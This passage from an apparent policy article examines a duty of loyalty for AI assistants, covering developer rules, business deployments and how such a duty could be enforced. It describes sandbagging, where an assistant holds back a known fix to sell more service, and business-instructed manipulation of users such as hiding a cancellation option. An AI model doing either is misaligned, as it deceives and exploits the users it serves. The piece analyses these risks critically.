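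| Loyalty, as Lange defines it | A commercial interest shaped the decision | Yes, but it is not yet law |

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for their models that come closer to a duty of loyalty than these laws do. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, guides the training of its general-access Claude models. It asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Apart from avoiding harm to Anthropic, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people.

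OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises regularly, also opposes flattery. A section from October 2025 discourages responses that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Versions from that year bar the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

Both documents prohibit what OpenAI calls sandbagging, which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is the best available. An assistant would break this rule if it knew how to fix a program but held back the solution to sell another month of service.

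A business that deploys Anthropic's or OpenAI's model can restrict it to certain tasks and give it a different name and personality. Under Anthropic's constitution, the business can't turn Claude against users. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not manipulate them through false urgency or threats. If a firm told Claude to hide the cancellation link until the third request, Claude should at least say on the first request that it can't help with cancelling. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's most important rules above a business's instructions, and the business's instructions above the user's.

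The experiments with sponsored flights showed that training doesn't guarantee that models follow such rules. The rules also cover only what the model does in a conversation. Managers could choose between two honest, helpful versions of an assistant by comparing return visits, and neither version would have broken a rule. Lange likewise argues that after a model's behavior is corrected, the company still makes its next decision under the same conflict.

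### Who could enforce a duty of loyalty?

Anthropic and OpenAI enforce their own documents and can rewrite them. A user who finds a breach can complain or leave, but probably can't sue just because the model broke a rule. Publishing the rules still creates some legal risk. If a company told the public that it trained its model not to encourage excessive use while secretly doing the opposite, a state could call the document deceptive. The state would have a much weaker case if the company had honestly tried to train the model that way and failed.

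A model provider can also suspend access for a business that misuses its model. But the provider earns money from every token the business buys, and it may not see enough to know that users are failing to get their refunds.

Outsiders can test for some breaches, for example by giving an assistant finished tasks, asking it to stop making further offers, and counting how often it makes them anyway. This would test Chesterton's description of the conduct, but whether the conduct is poor care or disloyalty depends on the company's reasons, which a conversation doesn't reveal. The Google emails about Chrome's address bar contained such reasons, and the public saw them only because of a lawsuit.

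Investigators can demand the same kind of records from AI companies. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI, and it is examining, among other things, features that encourage engagement (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The most useful documents would be the definitions of the company's success measures, the results of experiments on follow-up offers, and the messages in which managers decided what to release.

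Subpoenas work only if the company wrote its reasons down. Lange would therefore require it to record the basis for each decision that affects users. The company would also have to let reviewers with no commercial ties to it examine its training data, monitoring and costs, and publish what they find. Managers who know that reviewers will read the record may leave out the real reason. But the record would still show that they had seen the experiment, and they would have to explain why they kept the version that wasted people's time.
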